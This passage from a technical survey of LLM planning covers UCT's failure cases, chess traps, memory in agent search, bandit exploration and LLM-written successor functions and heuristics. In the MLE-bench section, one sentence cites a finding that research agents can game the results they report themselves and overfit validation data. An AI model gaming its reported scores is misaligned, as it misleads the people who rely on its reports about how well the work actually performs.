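*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree in which UCT, the usual selection rule, does extremely badly. At each level, the program can leave the best path for a fixed reward or stay on it. With four levels, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.75, at the second 0.5, at the third 0.25 and at the fourth 0. Staying on the path to the end gives 1. Until the program finds that reward, staying on the path always looks worse than leaving it.

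Let D be the number of levels. Suppose the program has visited some state on the best path *n* times, and its parent N times, when it first finds the reward of 1. Coquelin and Munos show that

N ≥ exp(n / (2D²))

UCT's exploration term grows only with the logarithm of the parent's visits, so a child that looks worse is visited again only after exponentially many visits to the parent. This delay compounds at each level, so in a tree of depth D the time to find the best plan grows like D − 1 nested exponentials.

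The inequality alone doesn't prove that conclusion, because its right-hand side is barely more than 1 when *n* is small, which gives no useful bound for the lowest levels. But before the program finds the reward, the state on the best path has a lower average than its sibling and gets at most half of the parent's visits. The count therefore at least doubles with each level up, until the exponential in the inequality gives a larger increase. With 20 levels, doubling gives at least 8,192 visits to the state seven steps from the start. The inequality then gives about 28,000 visits one level higher, about 1.6 quadrillion at the next, and a number with over 800 billion digits at the one after that, which is still four steps from the start.

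With ten levels, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 1,024 trials, which is no worse than trying every leaf once. But even six levels need at least 64 trials, and many language-model systems stop after a few dozen.

Coquelin and Munos analyse one remedy, a much larger exploration term near the top of the tree. It reduces the worst case to a single exponential in the depth, but the program then samples both branches almost evenly for a long time, even if one contains only zeros and the other only ones.

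### Traps in chess

An average can also be too high. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied chess moves that let the opponent force a quick win. They call the position after such a move a level-*k* trap if the opponent can force a win in *k* moves, counting both players' moves. About 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves in grandmaster games, counted the same way, had a trap at level 5 or below within one move.

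The opponent wins only with the right replies. Most other replies let the player escape the loss, so averaging over many continuations makes the trap look harmless. The table shows UCT's estimates on four boards, one for each trap level, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win.

| Trap level | UCT's preferred move | Move into the trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
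| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

The correct value of each trap move is −1. At levels 5 and 7, UCT gave these moves almost the same value as the move it preferred. Minimax, the classical method that assumes the best reply at every turn, finds a level-5 trap by searching six moves deep. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT as many positions to examine as minimax.

More computation did not reliably help. When UCT started inside the trap and could examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it recognised the level-3 trap, but its estimate for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15. It found the level-7 trap in only some runs. In the level-5 case, UCT spent almost 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, which it had not yet resolved.

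These chess results carry over only partly to a planner that chooses every action itself, because it doesn't face an opponent's best reply. They do apply to negotiation and other tasks in which someone works against the plan. In both the chess traps and Coquelin and Munos's tree, the evaluator's scores at the end of each line can be perfectly accurate. The search's estimates are misleading because of how the controller averages those scores and chooses where to sample next.

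### Separating the proposer from the controller

Changing one part of the system while keeping the rest fixed can show whether that part is at fault. In mathematics, the failed beam searches that Yu, Li and Wang examined seemed to fail mostly because of the evaluator, not the proposer.

For agents that write machine-learning programs, the proposer seems to matter more. In the Meta study *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions. The agents search over programs, using operators to turn one program into another. An operator might have the model draft, repair or improve a program. Toledo and colleagues varied the operators separately from the search policy, which was greedy, Monte Carlo or evolutionary.

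The best pairing of operators and policy raised the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. But with the operators of an earlier agent, AIDE, more advanced search policies brought only marginal gains, according to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026). We would expect this if AIDE's operators never proposed the missing programs, because a search policy only changes the order in which the search explores their edits and can't add new ones.

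The study also found that the evaluator is flawed, because agents choose programs by their scores on validation data, while the competition ranks them on separate test data. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives two reasons why the scores diverge. Agents can game results they report themselves, and a long search that keeps reusing the same validation data will eventually find programs that score well on them by luck. In the knapsack example, such a program corresponds to a wrong item with an inflated value, which a more thorough search is more likely to find.

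Whether a greedy search gets stuck also depends on the task. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both performed much better than the other four. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many changes led to improvements, and tree search or evolution on tasks where few did. An agent that started greedily and explored more broadly once progress stalled beat all six. The diversity of an agent's solutions had no significant link to its final result, so variety alone does not seem to be enough to keep a search from getting stuck.

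Newer agents have passed the 2025 results. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that its agent, MLEvolver, won medals in 16 of the 22 competitions in the smaller version of MLE-bench. AIDE's relative score implies 13 medals, or 59%, which is already more than Toledo and colleagues' best pairing achieved, probably because the underlying models have improved.

### Wasted branches in Go problems

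*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar errors in the models' own reasoning, using Go problems in which the player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Each model attempted the problems both with a choice of four first moves and with no suggestions. Bai and colleagues then had another model convert the reasoning text into a search tree and measured how much of the tree lay under wrong first moves.

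The table shows results, in per cent, for the easiest of three difficulty levels. The second column corrects for guessing, on the assumption that a model either identifies the answer or picks one of the four moves at random.

| Model | Correct, four moves given | Corrected for guessing | Correct, no moves given | Tree under wrong moves, four given | Tree under wrong moves, none given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
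| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 27.8 | 66.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.0 | 20.0 | 15.8 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 73.5 | 95.0 |

Bai and colleagues take the drop between the two conditions to mean that models know the right shapes but can't organise an open search. The correction makes this much less clear, because Kimi's drop shrinks from 24 points to 8 and DeepSeek-R1 does better without suggestions. Random guessing is only a rough model here, since the wrong options were plausible moves close to the right one and may have misled R1. Still, most of the apparent benefit of receiving the right move could come from having only four options.

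A model that divided its reasoning evenly among four moves would put 75% of its search tree under the three wrong ones. The four models put 67% to 74% there, so they barely favoured the correct move even when it was among the suggestions. This is the second failure, in which the right action is available but the model underrates it. Without suggestions, the share under wrong moves is higher, partly because the whole tree counts as wasted when the model never considers the right move. That figure therefore mixes moves that the model underrated with moves that it never proposed.

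Two conventional programs did the same problems with 200 simulations each. Plain Monte Carlo tree search solved 33% of the easy problems with four moves given and 5% without. KataGo, which guides its search with a neural network trained on Go, solved 97% with the moves given and 49% without. Both programs had the same search budget, so KataGo's advantage came mainly from better judgement about which moves to examine and how good the positions were. KataGo's lower score without the given moves may have another cause, because it plays to win the whole game and may choose a move elsewhere on the board.

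Bai and colleagues also read a sample of wrong answers and found all four failures. In some, the model never entered the correct branch. In others, it accepted a weak line because it overlooked the opponent's best reply, or it abandoned a branch that still worked. Sometimes it lost track of the stones, so everything it calculated afterwards applied to a different position. The paper's main text attributes failure to how models divide their effort among branches, but its error analysis describes a combination of faults. An outside controller could keep the abandoned branches open, and a few lines of code could keep the board correct. The system would need better proposals to find the missing moves and better evaluations to catch the overlooked replies.

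## Does external memory correct those errors?

External memory corrects an error of judgement only if something uses the stored information to change what the model proposes or how the program ranks the proposals. In the map example with towns A and B, the better town was stored on A*'s open list, but A* still returned the longer route.

### What each kind of memory can change

| Kind of memory | How the system uses it | What it can change |
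| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list | Code skips states that it has already expanded | Wasted repetition |
| Exact record of the current state | Code supplies the state, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it | Misread states |
| History, summaries and reflections | The prompt includes them | Proposals and scores, if the model uses what it reads |
| Counts, averages and novelty measures | A fixed formula turns them into a ranking | The order of the search |

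A search with a closed list is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, provided that the problem has finitely many states, expanding a state produces all its legal successors, and the controller continues until it finds a goal or has nothing left to expand. The search must end because every expansion adds a new state to the list, and it can't end without a plan until it has tried every state reachable from the start. The scores only affect how long the search takes, so the guarantee holds however bad they are.

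The guarantee fails if the proposer leaves out actions. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, a proposer that offers only whole-number steps eventually has nothing left to try. If the problem is known to have a solution, the empty open list shows that the proposer missed something, but not what. SEAL-C then adds the missing legal moves from the complete list of moves. The memory only shows when this correction is needed.

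### Going round in circles on the 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3 by 3 board. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 of these puzzles. In one test, a program listed the legal moves, applied the move the model chose, and prompted it again with the new board.

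No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit, although no 8-puzzle needs more than 31 moves. It averaged nearly 47 moves, which brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

The prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so this doesn't show that models loop even when they have a full record of visited boards. A model that obeyed the instruction not to undo its last move could not return to an earlier board in fewer than 12 moves, because the shortest loop sends the gap three times around a 2 by 2 square. To avoid that loop, the model would have needed to know about a board from 12 moves earlier. The program tracked visited boards, but it used them to end the run at the first repeat, whereas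 a closed list would have removed the move that caused the repeat from the model's options.

With a closed list and the ability to backtrack, every run would eventually succeed, since only 181,440 boards are reachable. But GPT-5-mini's wandering suggests this could take a long time. At two seconds and roughly half a cent per call, as in the earlier cost example, visiting every board would take about four days and cost about $860, while ordinary code can do it in seconds.

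Schepanowski and Ling also tested a different kind of memory, in which the models wrote the whole solution at once. After a failure, the program saved the last valid board and allowed up to three more attempts from there. GPT-5-Thinking's best success rate rose from 30% to 68%, but its prompts for the extra attempts also included an explanation of the failure and the length of the shortest solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had solved at most one puzzle on its first attempts, reached 18% when the program saved the board without mentioning the failure in the prompt. GPT-5-mini's best result was also 18%, under the same condition.

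When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, both GPT-5 models did steadily worse as the feedback became more detailed. So having the correct board was sometimes more useful to them than an explanation of what had gone wrong. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may use feedback better.

### Ranking states by how new they are

A fixed rule can use a record of visited states to change the ranking. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) builds on a rule that Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced in 2012. The rule treats each state as a set of facts, such as "B is on C" or "A is clear". A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of its facts that were never all true together in an earlier state. A state with a new fact has novelty 1. A state whose facts have all appeared before has novelty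 2 if some pair of them never appeared together. The search discards any state whose novelty is above a chosen limit.

In the three-block problem, C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C. The evaluator that counts goal conditions scored the correct first move, C to the table, below "B onto C". The novelty rule corrects this error because it doesn't use the evaluator's scores. All three opening moves lead to states with novelty 1, so a breadth-first search with this rule keeps them all.

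But a limit of 1 is too strict here. Once every block is on the table, the next correct move is to put B on C. Every fact in the resulting state has appeared before, including "B is on C", which the misleading opening move produced. The program therefore discards the state, and the search fails because every plan has to pass through it. With a limit of 2, the program keeps the state because B was never on C while C was on the table.

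The rule can make a search much smaller. Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, which can be described with 110 possible facts. Those facts form 5,995 pairs. With a limit of 2, the program keeps a state only if it contains a new fact or a new pair, so it can keep at most 6,105 states. According to Hamm and Ajanovic, most planning problems with a single goal condition need a limit of no more than 2. Problems with several goal conditions may need a higher limit, or the planner may have to work on the conditions one at a time.

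The Game of 24 also suits the rule. Its search trees contained 3,698 states on average, of which the program could discard 88.2%. No problem needed a limit above 3.

Many tasks don't come with a list of facts, so Hamm and Ajanovic replaced the formula with a yes-or-no question to the language model, which reads the earlier states and judges whether the new one is novel. They added this check to a Tree of Thoughts search that uses Qwen3 14B, a small open model. In the "separate" rows of the table, the model chose an action in one call and predicted its result in another. In the "combined" rows, it did both in one call. All results use depth-first search with the model's reasoning mode on, and each task has 50 problems.

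| Task | Solved without pruning | Tokens per problem | Solved with pruning | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, combined | 47 | 330,000 | 42 | 18,000 |
| Blocksworld, separate | 45 | 686,000 | 33 | 43,000 |
| Logistics, combined | 47 | 69,000 | 48 | 9,000 |
| Logistics, separate | 48 | 204,000 | 24 | 43,000 |
| Competition mathematics, combined | 38 | 9,000 | 42 | 10,000 |
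| Competition mathematics, separate | 36 | 12,000 | 35 | 11,000 |

Hamm and Ajanovic conclude that pruning cut token use by up to a factor of 20 for the same performance. The largest reduction in these results was a factor of 18, in Blocksworld, but it came with five fewer solutions. The largest reduction without a loss of solutions was a factor of almost eight, in Logistics, a delivery task. In mathematics, the novelty questions used about as many tokens as the pruning saved.

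Most of the benefit came from spotting duplicates. In a separate test, the model made the right decision in all 50 cases when most of the states to be discarded were exact repeats. When none were repeats but all still exceeded the novelty limit, it got at most one of 50 right. Hamm (2025), in a bachelor's thesis with the same title, also asked the model to give the novelty as a number. The model then got 29 to 32 of the 50 cases without repeats right, and a search that used these numbers solved 37 Blocksworld problems with 39,000 tokens each.

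Duplicate states were bound to be common in these Blocksworld tests. The problems had four blocks and so only 125 possible states, including those in which the robot hand holds a block, while a full search tree with two actions per state and a depth of eight has 510 nodes below the start. A closed list could have caught exact repeats without using any tokens. The model's judgement would be more useful where two differently worded texts describe the same state, but the separate test used standard wording for every state.

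Discarding duplicates can also lose solutions when the search has a depth limit. Suppose a depth-first search with a limit of eight steps first reaches a state at step six, and the goal is four steps further on. The search has to turn back before reaching the goal. If it later reaches the same state at step two, it could reach the goal within the limit, but the duplicate check discards the state. A* avoids this problem by reopening a closed state when it finds a shorter route to it. Discarding states in this way may account for some of the Blocksworld problems that pruning lost, though the results don't show how many.

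### Failed attempts in the prompt

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models*, compared planners that do and don't read their history, using 600 Blocksworld problems and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Each planner had 20 queries to a world model, each returning the result of one action in one state. The limit is meant for areas like robotics, where a query can require a slow physical simulation.

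The four main systems worked as follows:

- Tree of Interaction is a version of Tree of Thoughts that gets its states from the world model. The language model suggests two actions for a state and rates the states they lead to, without seeing any history. There is a breadth-first version, which keeps the best two states, and a depth-first version.
- ReAct chooses one action at a time and reads everything that has happened so far. To leave a bad position, it has to undo its own moves.
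- Boomerang writes a complete plan, and the world model runs it up to the first error. The model then reads the failed plan and the error message and writes a new plan from the starting state.

| Method | Success | Mean queries | Model calls | Input tokens | Input tokens per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 29% | 17.95 | 39.6 | 32,163 | 111,000 |
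| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 37% | 16.91 | 28.3 | 23,454 | 63,000 |
| ReAct | 52% | 13.06 | 13.7 | 51,263 | 99,000 |
| Boomerang | 78% | 12.15 | 5.7 | 38,236 | 49,000 |

The best classical planner in the comparison solved 63% within the same number of queries. Boomerang also did better than depth-first Tree of Interaction on three other tasks: 82% against 4% in Logistics, 89% against 31% in Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, and 57% against 17% in a cooking simulator.

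Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the two tree searches' low scores to their lack of history, because they discard information that would help with later choices. That is probably part of the reason, but the query limit also put these searches at a disadvantage. The breadth-first version uses two queries on the first level and four on each level after that, so with 20 queries it can look at most six steps ahead. Moving a block takes two steps in this version of Blocksworld, so even with perfect scores it could never find a plan with more than three block moves. The depth-first version can reach at most ten steps, and only if it never backtracks. Boomerang could test a 20-step plan in one go, and repeated queries didn't count again toward its limit.

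Including the history in the prompt was not enough to make a planner good, either. ReAct used more input tokens than any other method, but it often got stuck. In one example, it picked up a red block that it planned to put underneath others, put it back down, and kept repeating this. The prompt contained the record of earlier failures, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues observed that the model attended mainly to recent events.

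A variant called ReAct-Select could continue from any earlier state. In the example examined, it always chose the latest one, so it failed in the same way as ReAct.

With simpler rules for picking up blocks, one-shot plans did better than ReAct, solving about 64% of the problems, or 67% with step-by-step reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simpler rules removed a distinction that the model often got wrong. Still, it suggests that misunderstanding the rules caused many of the failures, and that a longer history is an inefficient way to deal with that.

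Boomerang's lead over ReAct could come from any of several differences. Boomerang plans the whole route, starts again from the beginning after an error, has a shorter history to read, and gets several attempts at a complete plan. The experiment did not include a version of Boomerang that writes a new plan without a record of its failed ones. The paper's percentages imply that a one-shot plan with step-by-step reasoning solved about 48% of the problems under the original rules. If every attempt at every problem had that chance, two attempts would solve 73% and three would solve 86%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so retries would help less than this, but they could still explain much of the gain.

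### Restarting without learning

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested Reflexion on 100 of the problems. When the program detected that the planner was in a loop, it returned to the starting state and asked the model to reflect on the mistake. This worked better than ReAct but not as well as Boomerang. The program's record ended each loop, but Reflexion often entered another after the restart, despite the model's written reflection.

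Boomerang had a similar weakness in long runs, where it often proposed plans that had already failed. Because query results were stored, a repeated plan used no new queries, but the model still had to read the history and write the plan again.

These repeats also count against the paper's theoretical explanation for Boomerang's success. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare Boomerang to posterior sampling, a method that keeps a probability for every possible version of the world's rules, draws one version at random, and plans as if it were true. They derive a limit on the expected number of impossible steps that Boomerang tries before it finds a plan, which holds if the language model updates its beliefs as posterior sampling requires. But the world model here is deterministic, so after a step fails, a planner that updated its beliefs this way would give zero probability to every version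 of the rules that allows that step, and would never propose the same failed plan again.

A simple check in code could reject a plan that contains a step known to fail. The model would then have to write a different plan, though not necessarily a better one.

### Does a summary work better than a raw history?

If models overlook early events in a long history, a short summary might help. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this on bandit problems. In the main version, GPT-4 chose one of five buttons in each round. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and the model had to find the best one by trying them. UCT faces the same kind of choice at every state in its tree, and its formula comes from UCB, an algorithm for bandit problems.

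The researchers presented the history as either a list of all rounds or a summary of the number of tries and the average reward for each button. Ordinary code calculated the summary. They also varied other parts of the prompt, such as whether it hinted at the need to explore or asked the model to reason step by step. A run counted as a failure if the model never chose the best button in the second half. The last column shows how often the method chose a button with the highest average so far.

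| Method | Rounds | Runs | Failed runs | Chose the current leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, full list | 100 | 10 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, summary | 100 | 10 | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, hint and reasoning, full list | 200 | 40 | 12% | 75% |
| GPT-4, hint and reasoning, summary | 200 | 40 | 3% | 68% |
| UCB | 200 | 1,000 | 2% | 81% |
| Always choose the leader | 200 | 1,000 | 47% | 100% |

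With the basic prompt, the summary made GPT-4 almost completely greedy and didn't improve its choices. The model kept pressing the button with the best average in the summary, even when the other averages rested on only a few tries.

With the hint and the reasoning, the summary seemed to help, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since 12% and 3% of 40 runs are about five runs and one run. The version with the full list also had the higher median reward over the 200 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect its failures to matter more in longer runs, since a model that never tries the best button can't find out that it is the best.

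Only one combination of model and prompt in the study explored reliably: GPT-4 with the hint, the reasoning and the summary. UCB does as well by applying a one-line formula to the same counts and averages. When the record is numerical and a good rule for using it exists, letting code apply the rule is safer than having the model read the record.

Summaries are harder to make for planning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages hardly shorten the history if the system tries each option only a few times. Most states in a search tree receive very few visits, so a useful summary has to combine similar states, and someone has to decide which similarities matter.

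*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) extends the experiments to problems where the best choice depends on the situation. Models used summaries well on small problems but did worse on moderately large ones. Reasoning models performed better but were slow or expensive. Results were better when a language model suggested a set of promising options and a standard bandit algorithm chose among them. This is similar to a tree search where the model proposes actions and UCT selects them.

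### A simulator that remembers

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, direct access to a planning simulator. The model could call tools to see the current state, list the legal actions, carry out one action, review its past actions, start again, and check a complete plan. It could therefore consult an exact record of the state and its own history whenever it chose.

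For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans without any tools. If a plan failed, a program cleared the prompt and requested another plan without mentioning the failure. Both systems had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld problems.

The model solved 68 problems with the simulator and 65 without it. Each version ran only once per problem, so this difference is weak evidence that the simulator helps. The model used about 255,000 tokens per solved problem with the simulator, compared with 45,000 when it made repeated plans without it. In total, it used about 14.4 million more tokens to solve three more problems. A classical planner solved 87 problems within the same time limit.

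The model with the simulator stopped early on six problems because it judged them unsolvable, but the model without the simulator solved four of them. A record of legal moves and past states evidently did not prevent this error.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback, which confirms that an action was legal and shows the new state but doesn't indicate whether the goal is any closer. A coding agent gets more help from a failed test, which points to a specific fault. The researchers propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after every step. That would test their explanation, but it would give the model a better evaluator as well as a memory.

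Stechly and colleagues found that when models repeatedly criticised and revised their plans, most of the gain came from having several attempts and an external check. Boomerang, too, may have benefited more from its retries than from its memory.

### Separate records for separate branches

When a plan produces large files or data tables, the system also has to keep each branch's results separate. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build machine-learning models by calling a sequence of tools, often more than 20. If every search branch changed the same table, a bad call in one could ruin it for the others.

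The program gives every state its own scratchpad, which holds only what the latest tool call produced. A later call can use anything stored along the path from the start to the current state, but nothing from other branches. If one branch deletes the wrong column, the search can return to an earlier state, where the original table is still stored. The scratchpads keep track of the state, but the system still has to judge which branch is best.

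LATS did poorly even with this memory. The growing record of messages and stored objects made the language model's scores inconsistent, and the search sometimes ranked failed branches above successful ones.

Chittepu and colleagues then used code to evaluate progress. The code inspects the scratchpad and tool messages and gives a reward for each completed stage, for example when no values are missing from the data. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini on six competitions, this search produced a valid result in a median of 70% of runs. The median was 10% for a search with the same scratchpads and written feedback but rewards only for a trained model or a finished submission, and 35% for LATS.

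The first two searches used the same memory, so the difference came from the better rewards. But those rewards depended on the memory, because the code could check the data only if the scratchpad held an exact copy. An accurate record helped correct the evaluator once a program read it instead of the language model.

This approach needs someone who knows the stages in advance, and the researchers wrote them specifically for this kind of work. An agent that wrote and revised Python code did better than all the planning methods in the study.

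### When the record preserves a mistake

A history can also lead the model to repeat itself. In the failed ReAct-Select run, the model first continued from the latest state. As the prompt filled with examples of this choice and the reasoning behind it, the model never chose differently. Hamm describes a related failure in Tree of Thoughts, where one bad response led to others. In one case, a yellow block was on top of a blue block, and the model repeatedly wrote that it had to clear the blue block before it could remove the yellow one.

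The same risk exists when a system carries experience from one problem to the next. For example, if ToolChain*'s plan memory contains a plan that reached its goal by a needlessly long route, the search will tend to favour that route again. Storing only plans that passed a test keeps out invalid plans, but not poor ones that still pass.

Even a closed list can make a mistake permanent. Suppose a language model serves as the world model and wrongly predicts that moving C to the table leads to a state the program has already visited. The program then skips that state and misses the best plan. Without the list, a later prediction might have been correct. Errors in the records therefore matter more when a program follows them strictly.

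### Varying only the memory

An experiment that isolates what memory contributes has to change only the memory and keep the model, the controller and the budget the same. The tests that removed LATS's reflections and ToolChain*'s memory terms come close, as do the longer bandit runs, which changed only the format of the history. None of them held the number of tokens constant or measured whether the memory corrected a particular error in the model's judgement.

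A suitable test could use Blocksworld problems with many deadlocks, where a model has to choose which blocks to move out of the way. For small problems, an exact solver can calculate the shortest plan from every state, so one can tell which action the model should have proposed and how wrong its scores were. The conditions might be:

| Condition | What the program remembers | What the prompt adds to the current state |
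| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | Only the states still waiting for expansion | Nothing |
| Closed list | Expanded states as well | Nothing |
| Full history | Same as the closed list | All failed attempts |
| Summary | Same as the closed list | Results of each kind of move, compiled by code |
| Reflection | Same as the closed list | The model's own notes on its failures |
| Unrelated history | Same as the closed list | Failed attempts from a different problem |

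The unrelated history controls for the effect of a longer prompt. If the real history works no better, the model isn't using the information in it.

The experiment could start from states where the model has already failed. Researchers would query the model many times from each state under every condition, count how often it proposes the necessary action, and record how it scores that action. This would show whether a memory supplies missing proposals or corrects scores that are too low, without the complications of a full search.

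The full searches should then run on equal token budgets, which leaves a search that keeps a history with fewer calls. With 200,000 input tokens and a basic prompt of 1,500, a search without history can make 133 calls. If the prompt grows by 300 tokens after every call, the same budget covers only 32. The history would have to improve the model's judgement enough to make up for about 100 lost calls.

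The test would also need more problems than most of these studies used. It would take about 390 independent problems per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same problems in every condition would probably reduce that number, since differences in difficulty would then affect all conditions alike.

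## Is it cheaper to have the model write the search program?

A planner can also have the language model write code for the rules of the problem, the heuristic, or both. An ordinary search program then runs this code on any number of problems without calling the model again. This is usually much cheaper than calling the model at every state, but it only works if someone can describe the problem precisely enough to program it and the code is correct.

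### The break-even rule

Suppose getting working code costs F once, and a search that calls the model at every state costs c per problem. If running the code costs almost nothing, solving N problems costs F with the code and N × c without it, so the code is cheaper after F/c problems. If running the code costs r per problem, the break-even point rises to F/(c − r) problems.

In the earlier example, the 50-expansion search with GPT-4o cost $1.19 per problem. The table uses that figure as c, along with two values of F from work described below and one made-up value for a programmer's time.

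| One-off cost | F | Code is cheaper from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 candidate heuristics from DeepSeek-R1 for one type of problem | $0.77 | the 1st problem |
| One heuristic with a computer-checked proof | $17.30 | the 15th problem |
| Half an hour of a programmer's time at $60 an hour | $30 | the 26th problem |

The code takes longer to pay off when the alternative is a reasoning model that answers directly. An answer of 36,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 36 cents, so the proved heuristic is cheaper from the 49th problem on.

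If F consists only of token costs, falling token prices lower F and c together and leave the ratio unchanged. But a programmer's time doesn't get cheaper in the same way. If model calls cost a thirteenth as much, the half hour of checking doesn't recover its cost until the 328th problem.

F also has to include failed attempts, and the rule assumes that both methods solve the same problems equally well.

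### Thought of Search

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues had GPT-4 write two Python functions for each type of problem. One, the successor function, takes a state and returns all the states one action away. The other, the goal test, checks whether a state is a goal. A person who understood the problem read the code and told the model about any errors. A standard breadth-first or depth-first search then used the functions.

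The researchers repeated this five times for each of four problem sets. All five versions of the code reached 100% accuracy on every set.

| Problem set | Problems | Average model calls | Time for the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9–6.8 seconds |
| Crosswords, 5 by 5 | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5–346 seconds |
| Blocksworld, 4 or 5 blocks | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6–9.7 seconds |
| PrOntoQA (logic questions) | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2–2.5 seconds |

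Katz and colleagues also estimated how many calls earlier methods would need for the same sets. For every method, they assumed five successors per state, ten rollouts and a beam width of five. For example, RAP makes one call at each step of a rollout, plus one more for each successor. The Game of 24 takes three steps, so RAP would need 3 × 10 + 5 × 3 × 10 = 180 calls per problem, or about 245,000 for the set.

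| Method | Game of 24 | Crosswords | Blocksworld | PrOntoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer per problem | 1,362 | 20 | 502 | 4,000 |
| ReAct | 4,086 | 200 | 8,032 | 24,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 102,000 | 5,000 | 201,000 | 600,000 |
| RAP | 245,000 | 12,000 | 482,000 | 1,440,000 |
| LATS | 286,000 | 14,000 | 562,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Thought of Search | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Only the last row was measured. The others come from formulas, and real runs may stop earlier. A call that writes a function also produces more text than one that suggests a single action. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large. At GPT-4-Turbo prices, all four sets would cost about $14,000 with RAP and $16,000 with LATS.

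The 100% accuracy is weaker evidence of how the method would do on hard problems. In the crosswords, every clue came with ten candidate answers that included the right one, so the program only had to fit them together. Tree of Thoughts has to generate the words itself, which is most of the difficulty of a crossword. The Blocksworld problems had at most 866 states each, and a search that can visit all of them will find the plan if the two functions are correct.

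This kind of search soon becomes too slow as problems grow, and it then needs a heuristic. The fastest Blocksworld code expanded about 90,000 states a second. At that rate, visiting all the states of a 10-block problem would take 20 minutes, and a 12-block problem would take about three days.

### Tests instead of a human reviewer

Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the human feedback with tests. Their system, AutoToS, uses three kinds of test written for the problem, illustrated here with the Game of 24:

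- States with a known status. The state [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] isn't, because one number is left over.
- Known successors. From [6, 4], the function must be able to reach [24], [2] and [−2], among others.
- A quick check that each step is plausible. Every operation combines two numbers into one, so a successor must be exactly one number shorter than the state before it.

The system first runs the goal tests. It then uses both functions in a breadth-first search on a few example problems and applies the plausibility check to every step. This search also detects functions that run for more than a second or change the state they were given. Finally, the system checks for missing successors. After each failure, it sends the model the state that caused the failure and asks for an explanation and a corrected function, calling the model at most ten times per function.

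The table shows average accuracy in per cent for two of the five models in the main tests. The final figures include only runs that passed the tests.

| Problem | GPT-4o, first code | GPT-4o, final | Calls | GPT-4o-mini, first code | GPT-4o-mini, final | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 70 | 100 | 3.4 | 26 | 100 | 8.8 |
| Blocksworld | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 0 | 83 | 10.0 |
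| Crosswords | 40 | 100 | 5.8 | 40 | 100 | 9.6 |
| Sokoban | 76 | 93 | 2.2 | 0 | 97 | 6.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 | 100 | 2.6 | 49 | 100 | 4.8 |

The feedback made a large difference, especially for the smaller model, and the number of calls stayed low. The 100% accuracy that Cao and colleagues report on all the domains is for the best of five runs, and not every model achieved it. Picking the best run requires a separate way to check the plans.

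A person still has to supply the tests or trust tests that a model has written. This takes less programming skill than debugging a successor function, but it requires knowing the rules of the problem.

### Heuristics written in Python

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had the model write only the heuristic. The rules came from a formal description in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. PDDL separates a domain (the rules of Blocksworld, for instance) from individual tasks, so one heuristic can serve every task in the domain.

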